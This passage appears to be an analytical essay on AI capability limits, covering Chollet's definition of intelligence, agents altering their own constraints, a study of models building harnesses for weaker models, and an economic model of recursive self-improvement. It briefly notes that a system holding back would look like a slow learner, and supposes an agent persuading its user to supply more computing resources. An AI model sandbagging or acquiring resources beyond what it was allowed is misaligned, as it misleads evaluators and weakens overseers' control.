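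Chollet also rejects a single scale for all minds, such as universal intelligence, and measures machines against people on tasks that matter to people. But he writes that developers may one day build systems that generalise better than people do, or over a wider range of tasks. That view is easier to defend than his 2017 claim that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more than a clever person.

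The definition leaves out some of what determines performance. It assumes that the system is trying to produce good skill programs without modeling why, so a system that held back would look like a slow learner. Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately, so a system can learn from very few examples and still need too much of these resources to be practical. Someone also has to decide whether notes and tools count as part of the system, a choice that made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence. Chollet says that other definitions may be valid.

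### Limits that hold only for a while

People can change their environment, unlike Simon's ant, which has to cross the beach as it is. Some AI agents can also change the conditions they work under, as Astra did when it wrote its own route-finding program for a maze game. A limit that is fixed over a short period may therefore not be fixed over a longer one.

A programming agent with too little memory can't get more during a ten-minute test. If it works on the same project for a week, it might rewrite its program to use less memory or persuade its user to provide a larger computer. Over a year, it might earn enough for the company using it to replace all its computers. Whether the agent can do a task may therefore depend on how long it has, so an evaluator who reports a limit should say how long the limit is likely to last and whether the agent is able, and allowed, to change it.

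### Harnesses built by stronger models

One agent can also change another's limits. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models build harnesses for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, without training it further. The tasks were four sets of questions about what people in a story or scene believe or want. Each builder got 195 sample questions with answers and could revise its harness without limit. The researchers then tested the finished harnesses on 3,900 questions.

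| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no added harness | 48.8% |
| The larger GPT-5.4, no added harness | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in harnesses it built itself | 65.6% or 70.6%, depending on the coding platform |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average over all 57 harnesses | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in the best harness, built by GPT-5.5 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in a harness designed by people | 93.9% |

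Better builders generally produced better harnesses. When Claude Opus 4.7 was the builder, raising its reasoning effort from low to extra high increased the average score from 71.1% to 85.6%. Testing the harness more often on the sample questions made little difference, so the quality of the builder's ideas seems to have mattered more than the amount of feedback.

Qian and colleagues describe this as transferring capability to the weaker model, but ordinary code answered many of the questions without using the model, including 86% of them in the best run. One of Opus 4.7's harnesses answered practically every question with code and scored 87.9%. These scores are evidence of what the builders could do, much as the scores in ComtradeBench's most helpful harness reflected the harness rather than the models.

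Some harnesses improved the model's own answers. One built by Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 46% of the questions with code and scored 87.0%. Even if the code was always right, the weaker model must have answered at least about 70% of the rest correctly, much better than its 48.8% without help. Replacing the model with random guesses in each harness would show more directly how much the model contributed.

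A harness that helps one model can lower the performance of another. Five builders raised the average score of a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 76.1% to 87.1%, but lowered its score in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and question set. Most of those losses were on questions it already answered well.

The harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini built for itself made it better at questions about beliefs, but the researchers didn't test whether they made it better at building harnesses. In a self-improving loop, each improvement has to help produce the next one, so even these harnesses don't show such a loop.

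### Does AI speed up AI research enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong such a loop is in AI research. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the outside inputs, such as human researchers and the computing power used for training, stopped growing. In their model, better AI adds to research effort, research finds more efficient ways to train AI, and more efficient training produces better AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

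- **The return to research.** Research effort and training efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so a 1% rise in effort goes with about a 1% rise in efficiency. This quantity is therefore 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. When efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*), the index rises by about 6.5 points.
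- **The effect of capability on research effort.** Nobody has measured this well. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point has to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At 15% per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. The true figure may be below 9%, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains and because research also depends on computing power for experiments.

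On these figures, AI doesn't yet improve research enough to sustain acceleration by itself. Progress can still be fast, because companies keep adding computing power and staff. The conclusion about acceleration depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which training efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, below their 9% estimate. If research effort has grown faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher than 15%.

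The loop may also be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more computers and data. This is one way around a bottleneck, as Yudkowsky expected.

Other limits could weaken AI self-improvement. AI might speed up coding while researchers still wait for experiments or run short of good data. It might also improve only part of the training process. If two steps each use half the computing power, eliminating the computing needed for one only halves the total. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the development process may preserve only part of a potential gain, and that progress may get harder as capability rises. Opposition outside the companies also matters. Cunningham and colleagues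 cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

Even a self-sustaining loop might mainly improve coding and other work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all useful abilities.

Chollet was right to look for bottlenecks, but whether they prevent acceleration depends on quantities that can change between model generations. AI companies could measure the most uncertain of these quantities by randomly assigning research teams a newer or older model and comparing how much research they complete.
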